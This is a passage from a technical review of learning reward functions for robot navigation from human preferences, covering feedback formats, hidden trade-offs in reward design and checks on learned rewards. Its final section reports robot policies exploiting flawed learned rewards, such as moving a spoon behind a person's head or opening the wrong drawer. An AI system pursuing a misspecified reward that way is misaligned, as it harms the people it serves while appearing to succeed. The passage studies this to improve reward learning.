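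For all three displays, participants were asked which of two paths they preferred. Other studies have asked for different kinds of feedback. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) invited raters to explain their choices in writing. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had people watch one movement and say how it should change. A University of Maryland group used yes/no questions in *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) and later used choices among alternative paths in *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026).

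| Study | What the rater sees | What the rater has to say | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Heuvel and colleagues | Two paths past a standing person | Which one they prefer | Any quality of the path that matters to the rater |
| Holk and colleagues | Two videos of a robot among three people | Which one they prefer and, optionally, why | The people's comfort and the robot's success, together |
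| Hirota and colleagues | One movement of a robot arm | How the movement should change | The user's wishes for a task |
| Seneviratne and colleagues, HALO | The view from the robot's camera | Whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in danger or behaving badly | What the robot can safely do |
| Seneviratne and colleagues, CHOP | A camera image with two paths drawn on it | Which path is "safer or more appropriate" | Mostly collisions, clearance and progress |

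### Adding words to a choice

Written reasons can help show which moment in a segment decided a comparison. In *PREDILECT*, GPT-4 checked each reason for three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature mentioned, it recorded whether the rater approved and whether the value was high or low. If a rater liked the robot's "slower pace", for instance, the software found the stretch of the preferred segment where the robot was slowest and treated it as praised.

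The reward model then learned from the choice and the reason together:

$$L = L_{\text{choice}} - \alpha_+ \sum_{\text{praised}} \lambda^{l}\,\hat r + \alpha_- \sum_{\text{criticised}} \lambda^{l}\,\hat r$$

*L*<sub>choice</sub> is the usual loss from the Bradley–Terry model, and the two α values set how much the reasons count. A step *l* steps before the end of a stretch has weight λ<sup>*l*</sup>, so earlier steps count for less. Minimizing the total loss raises the scores of praised steps and lowers those of criticised ones. The paper prints the two added terms with the opposite signs, presumably by mistake, since its text describes this same effect.

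Holk and colleagues tried this with 40 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who watched a simulated Pepper robot move between three people. Half the workers only made choices, and the other half could also give reasons. Each group gave 400 answers, counting those where the worker had no preference. The policy trained with reasons reached a reward of about 0.8, while the one trained on choices alone levelled off at about 0.6. The paper does not report what people thought of the finished robots, so this is better evidence that reasons make learning more efficient than that they make pedestrians more comfortable.

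Workers gave a reason for 61% of the choices in which they had a preference. One preferred a video "because of the fast speed", while another liked a robot for moving more slowly. From their choices alone, it would be hard to tell whether these two disagreed about speed or had paid attention to different things.

Some of this information never reached the reward model. GPT-4's readings matched a human labeller's 86% of the time on the feature, 77% on approval or disapproval, and 80% on high or low. Nearly 12% of the features it reported were ones the labeller had not found in the text. It misread speed most often, and the researchers suspect this is because a robot has to be fast to reach its goal but slow to make people feel safe.

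The system can also misinterpret correct statements. One worker wrote "Did not hit a human", which GPT-4 turned into approval of a large distance from people. The worker may have wanted a large distance, but the sentence is only about a collision. Current language models would probably make fewer such errors than GPT-4, but they still could not record a complaint that the robot drove between two friends, because the list has no such feature and GPT-4 was told to ignore anything outside it.

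The workers were also instructed to judge the robot both by how comfortable they would feel as the people in the video and by how well it achieved its goal. If a worker chose a robot that passed close to someone but arrived quickly, the choice alone doesn't show that the pass was comfortable.

Hirota and colleagues had people respond in words to a single movement instead of comparing two. In their experiment, a real robot arm reached for a spoon in a toy kitchen, and a person who had watched it might type "move farther from the stove". The software represents movements and sentences as lists of numbers. It had learned from earlier examples to arrange these so that adding the numbers for that sentence to those for the observed movement gives the numbers for an imaginary movement that stays farther from the stove. The reward model is then trained as if the person had compared the two movements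 and chosen the imaginary one.

The software also infers something from what the person left out. Because the person could have asked for any change, the software assumes that the one they chose would help more than the others. That seems reasonable for a kitchen task, although people may also mention whatever is easiest to put into words.

Ten people trained the arm with both comparisons and sentences, giving 20 answers each way. Sentences took 11% less time per answer, even though people had to type them, because there was only one movement to watch. People also rated the movements the software learned from sentences more highly. Still, eight of the ten called comparisons convenient, compared with six for sentences.

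A robot on a pavement would learn from "give him more room" which way to change its behaviour, but not by how much. Hirota and colleagues note that the method is limited to objects it has seen in training and needs further work to handle vague remarks such as "Be careful around that stove." "Be more considerate" would presumably cause the same difficulty.

### Asking about the robot's route

Both Maryland studies used recordings in which operators drove robots around a university campus in Texas. The annotators saw each scene from the robot's camera, which makes it easy to judge whether the robot will fit through a gap but hard to judge what it is like to have a robot come through it.

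For HALO, annotators answered the five yes/no questions for about 107,000 frames of these recordings. They could carry their answers forward until something in the scene changed. The software generated a grid of alternatives from the speed and turn that the operator had chosen. It scored each alternative by how close it was to the operator's choice, and a "yes" for one direction moved at least 95% of the probability to that side. It then ranked all the alternatives by score and trained the reward model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. In this model, each place in the ranking, starting with the first, goes to one of the remaining alternatives with odds that depend on their scores.

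In this way, five answers produce a long ranking. Most of the order comes from the operator's driving and the scoring formula, so the ranking is not a detailed record of the annotator's preferences. The questions are about what is feasible, but the software treats the answers as preferences. On the pavement, an annotator might truthfully say that the robot can turn left, into the gap between the two friends, and the reward model would learn that turning left is a good idea.

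The fifth question has a similar problem because it covers both immediate danger and "suboptimal" behaviour. If the annotator says yes, the software replaces the operator's choice with a different movement, usually a slower one with a sharp turn. The answer doesn't record whether the robot was about to hit a wall or was being rude.

HALO worked well for getting a robot to its destination. In ten runs at each of three locations, a policy trained on its learned reward succeeded 80%, 90% and 80% of the time. The same training method with a hand-written reward succeeded 50%, 10% and 0% of the time. The third location was a corridor with glass walls, which a conventional planner using laser sensors failed to detect. At the second location, the policy often passed closer to pedestrians than a planner that used the same learned reward and succeeded 70% of the time. The team measured success, path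 length and similarity to the operator's path, but did not ask the pedestrians anything, so the results don't show whether they preferred the policy or the planner.

The robot also sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned towards it once the obstacle was out of view. Seneviratne and colleagues attribute this to the camera's narrow field of view. For the same reason, the robot's reward could stop accounting for a person walking beside it.

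CHOP gives annotators alternative paths to compare. For each of 187,920 camera images, the team drew four paths: the one the operator had taken, two copies of it rotated to either side, and one that was longer or shorter and led towards the side the annotator favoured. Four paths make six pairs, so the dataset has about 1.13 million comparisons. The team used these to adapt three existing navigation models and to train a reward model, which correctly predicted 83% of the comparisons in recordings not used to train it.

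Two of CHOP's eight annotators judged each image independently, and they agreed 79.3% of the time. In comparison, de Heuvel's participants made the same choice across displays only 67 to 69% of the time, even though CHOP's annotators could also answer "both bad" or "no preference". The likely reason is that many of CHOP's choices were easier. A rotated path can lead straight into a wall, whereas de Heuvel and colleagues had removed every path with a collision. The high agreement may therefore only mean that people can recognise an impending collision, and it does not establish that they agree on what counts as polite robot behaviour.

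In 45 runs with a four-legged robot, the reward-trained versions reached the goal 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for versions trained to copy the operators. The reward-trained versions also kept farther from obstacles, but the clearance figure doesn't distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles, such as pillars.

Annotators asked which path is "safer or more appropriate" have to decide for themselves what to do when the safer path is the less appropriate one. For example, a robot that stops in the middle of the pavement may be very safe but annoy the people around it. Speed is also hard to judge. A line drawn on a still image doesn't show how fast the robot will follow it, so two passes that look identical to an annotator could feel quite different to the person being passed.

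### Reading reactions instead of asking

People near a robot also react to it without being asked. They may look at it, frown or step aside. *Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance during Navigation Tasks* points out that surveys can disrupt an encounter, so inferring opinions from reactions is an attractive alternative. For a delivery robot, another advantage would be that the data come from the people it meets.

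Training software to infer people's opinions from their reactions requires data on both. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023) introduced SEAN TOGETHER, a dataset for this purpose. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets that recorded their gaze as they followed a robot through a simulated warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments, and they rated how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. The dataset has 2,964 samples from 60 people and took months to collect.

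*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) used these data to predict whether a rating would be high (4 or 5 out of 5) or low (1 to 3) from the preceding eight seconds. The model had an F1 score of 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clarity of intention. The F1 score combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of actual cases the model finds, and a perfect model scores 1. As a rough guide, if half the ratings were high, a model that always predicted "high" would score 0.67 for high ratings. So these predictions are useful but far from reliable for any one person.

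They also reveal little about faces or gaze, because the model did not use them. Its inputs were how the robot turned and moved relative to its goal, and how the distance between person and robot changed. A robot that spins on the spot or heads away from its goal looks incompetent, and software can detect that mostly from the robot's movements.

A model can predict people's ratings accurately and still be a poor guide to how a robot should act. Diehl and colleagues give the example of a model that associates high competence ratings with the person standing close to the robot. Reducing the distance would not necessarily improve the rating, because people may come closer when they already trust the robot. A delivery robot that treated the correlation as causal would move closer to pedestrians to improve its ratings.

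To avoid this, the team specified in advance which factors could cause which, and used the model to search for the smallest change in the robot's behaviour that should raise its rating. In an online study, these changes raised the perceived competence of poor behaviour by 83%. This is a strong result, but the way of asking had changed: the training data came from people walking behind the robot in virtual reality, and the test used ratings from people online. Competence is also different from comfort. The participants in the warehouse needed the robot to guide them, but the two friends on the pavement could find it competent and still want it to keep its distance.

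Stepping aside seems closer to what a passer-by experiences. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measures how much people turn away from their goals and change speed near a robot, on the grounds that comfortable, productive people usually walk directly and smoothly. This is plausible, but Neggers and colleagues found no link between how far people stepped aside and their comfort ratings. People may step aside out of habit without minding, or keep straight on and resent the robot.

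Facial expressions are also ambiguous. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people watched a robot dance and then told it whether it had danced correctly. Those who smiled and nodded usually said yes, and those who frowned or shook their heads usually said no. But some participants hardly changed their expression, and one frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again before saying yes. *REACT* (2024) found preliminary evidence that interpreting a reaction requires knowing what has already happened between the person and the robot. A robot that passes a stranger on the pavement usually has only a few seconds of such history.

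Until recently, researchers used predictions of this kind mainly to evaluate robots. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not used perceived competence to adapt a robot's navigation while it was driving, and aims to do this on a real robot. If such a robot learned from the reactions of passers-by, it would miss some of the people who dislike it most, because anyone who crosses the street as soon as they see it is too far away for it to read their face.

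## Trade-offs that nobody stated

A reward function reduces a trip to a single total. A robot can therefore make up for passing close to someone by arriving sooner, and the function determines how much sooner it has to arrive. This trade-off exists whether an engineer wrote the function or software learned it from comparisons. Anything the function leaves out has a weight of zero, so the robot will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in reward.

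### Finding the point of indifference

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out exchange rates for reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. Suppose a car can stay parked or set off, and if it sets off, it either reaches its destination or crashes halfway. They calculate the total reward, *G*, for each outcome and look for the probability of success, *p*, at which setting off and staying parked are worth the same:

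$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

When the chance of success is *p*, the car earns the same on average whether it sets off or stays put. With any higher chance, it earns more by setting off. Converting *p* into kilometres per collision allows a comparison with accident statistics.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" covers 19 publications and examines ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to calculate how often a car could crash before its reward function favoured staying parked. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked, so the car would do better to set off even if it were certain to crash. By the paper's rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where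 real-world standards don't apply.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they chose their reward functions for driving. All eight had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably, so the trade-offs those numbers imply were presumably unintended. A large collision penalty can hinder learning, because an untrained car crashes constantly and may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

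### What the hand-written formula pays for space

The hand-written formula from crowd navigation gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. Assume that a collision ends the trip and that a robot that waits until its time runs out scores 0. Waiting then earns more than crashing, so this formula does better than seven of the nine for cars. Without discounting, the point of indifference is where

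$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-0.25) = 0, \quad \text{so } p = 0.2$$

Trying to get through the crowd scores better than waiting as long as the risk of a collision is below 80%. At 80% risk, on a 100-metre route with collisions halfway along, the robot would have one collision every 75 metres on average. To lower the limit to 1%, the collision penalty would have to be 99, about 400 times as large.

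Training maximises total reward, and a trip without a collision scores higher than one with a collision, so the low penalty need not produce robots that hit people on four trips out of five. But it does affect smaller decisions. Suppose a trip takes 40 steps and the discount is 0.99 a step, so that a reward loses 1% of its value for each step it is delayed. Arriving is then worth 0.669, and one step of delay reduces the expected total by 0.0067. One extra percentage point of collision risk, halfway along, reduces it by 0.0087. A shortcut that saves two steps therefore raises the expected total even if it makes the robot one percentage point more likely to run into someone.

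The trade-off between personal space and delay can be calculated in the same way. A robot that spends one step at 0.1 m from a person loses 0.05. Near the goal, it loses about the same amount from a delay of five steps (1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049). If the robot is still 40 steps from its goal, it loses less for each step of delay, so one step that close to a person is equivalent to nearly eight steps of delay. The formula thus protects people near the start of a route more than people near the destination, which probably nobody intended.

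With a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the penalty near the goal would equal one step of delay rather than five. Researchers usually choose the discount because it helps the software learn, not because of any view about pedestrians. Readers often can't work out the consequences of that choice. Of the ten driving publications that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, its discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip.

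### The constant that comparisons leave open

A learned reward function has exchange rates too, but comparisons of short segments do not determine all of them. Wang and colleagues used segments of 35 steps. Suppose the reward model gives two segments the totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, and someone then adds a constant, *c*, to the score of every step. Both totals rise by 35*c*, and the difference between them stays the same:

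$$(R_1 + 35c) - (R_2 + 35c) = R_1 - R_2$$

Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, no number of answers can reveal *c*.

Whole trips differ in length, however, so there the constant does not cancel out. Suppose a direct path takes 60 steps and a detour around two people takes 100, and there is no discounting:

| | Direct path, 60 steps | Detour, 100 steps | Path with the higher total |
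|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | Detour |
| *c* = +0.01 | 5.6 | 6.2 | Detour |
| *c* = −0.01 | 4.4 | 4.2 | Direct path |

The totals are equal when *c* is −0.005. All three versions of the reward model fit the raters' answers equally well, but one sends the robot past the two people instead of around them. A negative *c* penalises the robot for time spent on the trip. If the penalty is large enough, even a collision can increase the robot's total reward, provided that it ends the trip. A positive *c* rewards the robot for time spent on the trip, and if it is large enough, the robot gets the highest total by never arriving.

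Because the raters don't set *c*, its value may depend on the network's random starting weights, a penalty on large weights or the range of scores the network can produce. Engineers can also shift the scores so that they average zero, but then the penalty for taking longer depends on which movements are in storage.

Knox and colleagues proved in their work on regret that even unlimited answers may not be enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the one behind people's choices. This can happen when people choose between trips by summed reward and trips from the same starting point can differ in length.

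Comparisons are also a poor guide to how much risk people accept. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of human answers unchanged. One kind is a choice between lotteries, where each option is a set of possible trips with their probabilities. Finding a person's point of indifference involves choices of this kind, but a rater watching recordings never faces one, because each recording either contains a collision or doesn't.

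The reward model has to assign a number to a collision. If 99 in 100 raters choose the segment without one, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two segments is 4.6. If 999 in 1,000 do, it is 6.9. The remaining rater probably clicked the wrong button, so the penalty for hitting someone depends partly on how often raters misclick.

### Longer clips, task rewards and limits on the score

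The most direct remedy is to have people compare whole trips. If 60% of raters prefer the direct path in the example, its lead should be 0.41, which requires *c* to be about −0.015. But the raters then have to judge time well, and some evidence suggests they find this hard. Participants in a study by Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020), *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, had difficulty judging a simulated robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, so the team displayed numbers beside the recordings. A rater who is bored by a long video may also value time differently from someone waiting for a parcel.

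Short segments could be enough if people judge them by more than the reward they contain. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. In the example, a rater who judges by regret would notice that after 35 steps the direct path has 25 steps left and the detour has 65. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that if people add the value of the final situation to the reward collected so far, their choices determine the reward function except for its scale and an added constant. That constant makes no difference to a robot that keeps moving for ever, but it does if the trip ends on arrival.

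Many engineers add a hand-written task reward that includes a penalty for every step. The effective penalty may differ from the written one, because the learned reward can contain a constant *c* that is also added at every step. If the written penalty is 0.01 and *c* is +0.01, the two cancel and the robot is not penalised for taking longer.

A penalty per step can also have no effect. Choi and colleagues deduct 0.01 at every step to encourage their robot to hurry. Their training episodes last 1,000 steps, and the robot receives a new goal whenever it reaches one, so every policy loses the same 10 points. Speed is worthwhile because a faster robot passes more waypoints, each of which earns 1. Another possible remedy is therefore to make all episodes equally long, so that *c* cancels in training as it does in the comparisons. The value of time then depends on the reward for reaching goals,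 which engineers can at least see.

Limiting the range of the learned score keeps *c* from becoming extreme but does not determine its value. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) trained a reward model with scores between 0 and 1. Software produced the rankings by adding increasing amounts of random movement to copies of a demonstrated path and ranking the noisier copies lower. The team then shifted and stretched the scores to run from −10 to 0. (The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed, but the text gives the range.) A step that scored 0.9 now scores −1, and a step that scored 0.5 now scores −5. Every imperfect step lowers the total, so the robot has a reason to finish. If the scores had run from 0 to 10 instead, they would have fit the same rankings but rewarded the robot for taking longer.

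The same paper shows how a penalty for closeness can conceal a price on time. The robot loses reward at every step it spends within 2 m of a person. A wider circle around the person takes more steps, so the robot pays a smaller penalty more often. For a half-circle at distance *d*, the number of steps is proportional to *d*, which gives these relative totals:

| Distance from the person | Penalty proportional to 2 − *d* | Penalty proportional to (2 − *d*)² |
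|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 m | 0.75 | 0.38 |

With the first penalty, a robot circling at half a metre could reduce its total penalty by moving closer, but not by moving out to one metre. De Heuvel and colleagues chose the squared version for this reason, and their preliminary experiments supported the choice. By this calculation, though, the squared penalty works as intended only beyond about 0.67 m. Inside that distance, shortening the path again reduces the total penalty more than coming closer increases it.

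### When a rule replaces the rater

Human answers are expensive, and people disagree. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, avoid both problems by having a rule label the pairs. SPLC stands for social preference learning for crowd navigation, but no person expresses a preference at any point. The software takes 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments from recordings of a simulated robot and labels them as follows:

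| Pair of segments | Label |
|---|---|
| Only one contains a collision | 0.9 for the segment without it |
| Neither or both contain a collision | 0.7 for the segment that gets further towards the goal, adjusted for closeness to people |
| Collisions and progress are both equal | 0.5 for each, adjusted for closeness to people |

The adjustment for closeness is

$$\alpha = 0.1 \tanh\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_1}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}\right)$$

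Here μ is the share of steps the robot spends in a person's danger zone. The two segments in the pair have the values μ₀ and μ₁, and the denominator is the range of μ across the dataset. The formula has a cap of 0.1, but the adjustment always stays below 0.08 because the fraction is never larger than 1 and tanh(1) is 0.76. The segment with more progress therefore gets a label between 0.62 and 0.78, so it always counts as better.

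Suppose the delivery robot drops back behind the man on the pavement in one segment and squeezes past him without touching him in the other. The rule always labels squeezing past as better, even if the robot spends every step in his danger zone. A lead in progress of one centimetre counts as much as a lead of three metres.

These labels also imply how much worse a collision is than falling slightly behind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of 2.2 in total reward and a label of 0.7 to a lead of 0.85, which makes hitting someone only about 2.6 times as bad. The fitted reward model won't reproduce these numbers exactly, because one network has to fit all 2,000 pairs. It may even score a considerate segment higher when the difference in progress is tiny, since a network cannot easily learn such a sharp step, but that would be a side effect of the fit.

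Chen and colleagues argue that their criteria reduce the bias from subjective human judgements and capture broad social norms. A rule is consistent and anyone can read it, unlike a rater's reasons. But the researchers also made a subjective judgement when they ranked progress above closeness, and they applied it to every pair. Because the segments are all the same length, the labels don't determine how much weight to give time, and human answers wouldn't either.

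The team compared the resulting robots with robots whose reward came from human-labelled comparisons, following the *NaviSTAR* method. They trained each kind with three reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from stored recordings, and tested each robot on 500 simulated trips among six pedestrians:

| Algorithm | Labels | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
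| IQL | Human | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0% | 11.10 s |
| IQL | Rule | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 11.37 s |
| CQL | Human | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% | 10.86 s |
| CQL | Rule | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% | 11.18 s |
| TD3BC | Human | 62.2% | 7.0% | 30.8% | 16.74 s |
| TD3BC | Rule | 90.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 11.90 s |

The rule-based reward led to more successful trips than the human-labelled reward with all three algorithms. With IQL, the difference is only seven trips out of 500, which could easily be chance. With CQL, the difference is large and comes entirely from fewer collisions. With TD3BC, nearly all of it comes from fewer trips running out of time. The paper describes the gains as consistent across all measures, but the human-labelled reward gave shorter average times with IQL and CQL and slightly fewer collisions with TD3BC.

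With human labels, 30.8% of trips ran out of time under one algorithm, but none did under the other two. The human-labelled reward may have penalised delay too little, but that can't fully explain the failures.

The choice of measures is a more basic problem. The rule rewards avoiding collisions and making progress, and the test measures collisions, arrivals and time. If human raters had been willing to give up some progress so that the robot would leave people more room, the test would have recorded only the lost progress. The comparison is good evidence that the rule helps robots reach their goals in simulation, but it doesn't show which robots pedestrians would prefer to have around them, because the team didn't measure distance from people or ask for anyone's opinion.

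### Letting people see the price

Finding points of indifference also works for learned rewards. Engineers could take a recording of a robot passing a person, vary the gap between them, and see how many seconds of waiting give the same total reward. A neural network's trade-off between distance and waiting time can differ in every scene, so they would have to repeat this for many scenes. Knox and colleagues recommend their checks as a partial test of learned rewards, since there is usually no correct reward function to compare them with.

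They also suggest expressing everything in money, so that engineers can add up different effects without inventing weights. This is partly possible already, because governments put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. There is no comparable figure for the discomfort of having a robot pass too close.

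Another option is to use time as the common unit and ask people directly. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), users drew traffic rules on a map of a simulated industrial facility, marking one-way and two-way roads, speed limits and areas for robots to avoid. The robot at first obeyed every rule. Users then saw two routes for the same task, one of which might break a rule but save time, and chose the one they preferred.

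Each rule has a hidden weight in seconds, the time saving that would justify breaking it. A route's penalty is its duration plus the weights of the rules it breaks. Suppose a route that breaks no rules takes 90 seconds and a route through an avoidance area takes 60. A user who chooses the shorter route gives that rule a weight of at most 30 seconds, and a user who chooses the longer one gives it at least 30. Further choices narrow the range. The constant *c* is not a problem here, because users compare complete routes and each second of travel always adds one second to the penalty.

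Nearly all users accepted some alternatives. After at most 20 choices, the robot's performance, measured by task completion time, had improved by 14% on average. It improved most for users whose rules had caused the longest delays, and different users' rules became more alike. Many people seem to have drawn rules without realising how much they would slow the robot down, and changed their minds once they saw the effect.

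However, the procedure could only loosen the rules. It started by treating every rule as almost unbreakable, and it prioritised questions about the tasks with the largest possible time savings. Users saw how much time a rule added, but because the facility was simulated, they never experienced working in an area that a robot now crossed. The 14% therefore measures faster deliveries, not a better balance between speed and people's comfort.

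### Weights that can change after training

A person can also adjust a trade-off after training if the policy receives the weight on each objective as an input. The software trains the robot with many different sets of weights, and the robot learns to behave differently for each.

De Heuvel and colleagues gave their robot weights for three styles: keeping its distance from a person, saving time and imitating the demonstrated path. The weights add up to one, while the rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions stay fixed. Each setting therefore implies an exchange rate between distance and time that anyone can calculate. At full weight, the time penalty is 10 per step, and the closeness penalty is 3.46 for a step at 1 m from the person. If the two weights are equal, the closeness penalty for that step equals the time penalty for about a third of a step. At 90% for distance and 10%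 for time, it equals the time penalty for about three steps.

In simulation, the robot reached its goal on every trip at all the settings tested. With the full weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 m, compared with 0.64 m for a robot trained only to reach its goal and avoid collisions. But to leave the person more room, the robot passed closer to boxes and other obstacles, a trade-off that the weights did not include. De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the risk of a collision. The person stood still, as in de Heuvel's study of displays.

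Choi and colleagues used comparisons to choose values for seven adjustable numbers in their robot, including its top speed, the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, and the penalty for coming within a certain time of colliding with another moving agent. Three robotics researchers and two designers made 100 comparisons of robots delivering drinks in a simulated café. They agreed beforehand that the robot should move at about walking speed, keep enough distance from people and not change direction too often.

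The chosen setting had a top speed of 1.04 metres per second. The robot lost 0.99 for every step that brought it within 3.53 seconds of a possible collision with another agent, almost as much as it earned for reaching a waypoint. The five participants preferred this setting to randomly chosen ones in 27 of 30 simulated comparisons and 28 of 30 comparisons using videos of a real robot. These are strong results, but random settings are easy to beat, and the same participants' answers had determined the setting.

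Choi and colleagues also capped the penalty for near-collisions at 1 and the time threshold at 4 seconds, which may have affected the outcome. Participants chose values close to these limits, and might have chosen more cautious ones if the range had been wider. The screen could also have influenced their choices, because it showed running totals of the researchers' own scores for progress, stops and near-collisions.

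Adjustable weights make a bad trade-off easy to correct, but someone still has to choose the weights. On a pavement, that would normally be the robot's operator, which benefits from every second saved, while the pedestrian ahead of the robot has no way to change them.

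## What the trained robot does, and how its comfort is measured

Training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, including behaviour that no rater has judged. Engineers usually check a reward model by setting aside some of the comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. But those comparisons come from the same recordings as the rest, so the check covers only the kind of behaviour that raters saw.

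### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much this check is worth. They gave simulated robot arms three tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Software answered the comparison queries according to a known "true" reward function. The team could therefore train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

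| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model had learned from 52,326 comparisons, about 35 times as many as FAPL used. In all three tasks, the failing policy earned a higher total learned reward than the successful one, so the problem was in the reward models rather than the search for a good policy.

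The feeding task shows how this happens. Let *x* be the signed distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward falls as |*x*| grows. In most of the recordings the spoon was in front, where *x* and |*x*| are equal, so a reward that falls as *x* grows predicts the comparisons almost as well as the true reward. But this second reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further behind the head. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

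A delivery robot could fail in a similar way. Suppose raters compare passes at distances between 20 cm and 1 m and prefer the wider ones. A reward proportional to distance fits their answers, and so does one that levels off at about 90 cm, as comfort did in the study by Neggers and colleagues. But under the first reward, 5 m is far better than 1 m, so the robot might cross the road whenever it detects a pedestrian.

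Tien and colleagues also studied what makes the problem worse. In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included the speed of the arm's joints, which was not part of the true reward. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs helped a great deal. Errors in the answers also made the behaviour much worse, although the reward models still predicted unseen comparisons well. One model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

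Leaving out relevant inputs is also harmful. When the feeding model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot could do the task without that information, since a policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, but the reward model could not learn from answers that depended on the food. FAPL's reward model also lacks relevant inputs, namely walls and the speed of pedestrians.

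These experiments are harsher than FAPL's training in one respect, because the team collected all the comparisons before training any policy, whereas FAPL's raters judged new behaviour as it appeared. A rater who saw the spinning arm would presumably reject it. Tien and colleagues recommend repeated questioning but explored it only briefly. When they penalised the policy for straying from the recorded behaviour, it performed even worse.

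### More successes and more errors

Another common check is whether the robot succeeds more often after training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that this can also give false reassurance. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot's movements. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer errors rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

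The same pattern appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials for each kind of policy, wrong-drawer errors rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer's scores, but only to 10.0% with the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that maximises reward but penalises the policy for departing from its starting behaviour. The best policy then makes each possible run, τ, more or less likely according to its reward:

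$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all runs. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer errors 0.61, but the average over all runs was only 0.32 because most runs achieved very little. Both therefore became more common, replacing some of the runs that achieved little.

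The same could happen on a pavement. Suppose a partly trained robot makes 20% of its trips considerately, squeezes past people on another 20% and gets stuck on the other 60%. If the reward model scores these trips 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and β is 0.5, the formula gives 37% considerate trips, 30% squeezing and 33% stuck. Arrivals rise from 40% to 67%, but trips where the robot squeezes past people also rise, from 20% to 30%, even though the reward model ranks all three kinds of trip correctly.

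Engineers can look for this before training. They run the starting policy, label each run by its outcome and check whether runs with the unwanted outcome score higher than the runs they compete with. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the paper's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. For a delivery robot, though, someone would have to know which unwanted outcome to label, and a team that had never thought about robots driving between two friends would not find that fault.

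*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses ambiguity in the comparisons themselves. In its example, a person always prefers a robot arm to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. These comparisons don't show whether size or colour matters, so the reward model may later score a small red box above a large blue one. Similarly, if a robot on the pavement always slows down when it gives people more room, the comparisons don't show whether people like the slower speed or the extra room.

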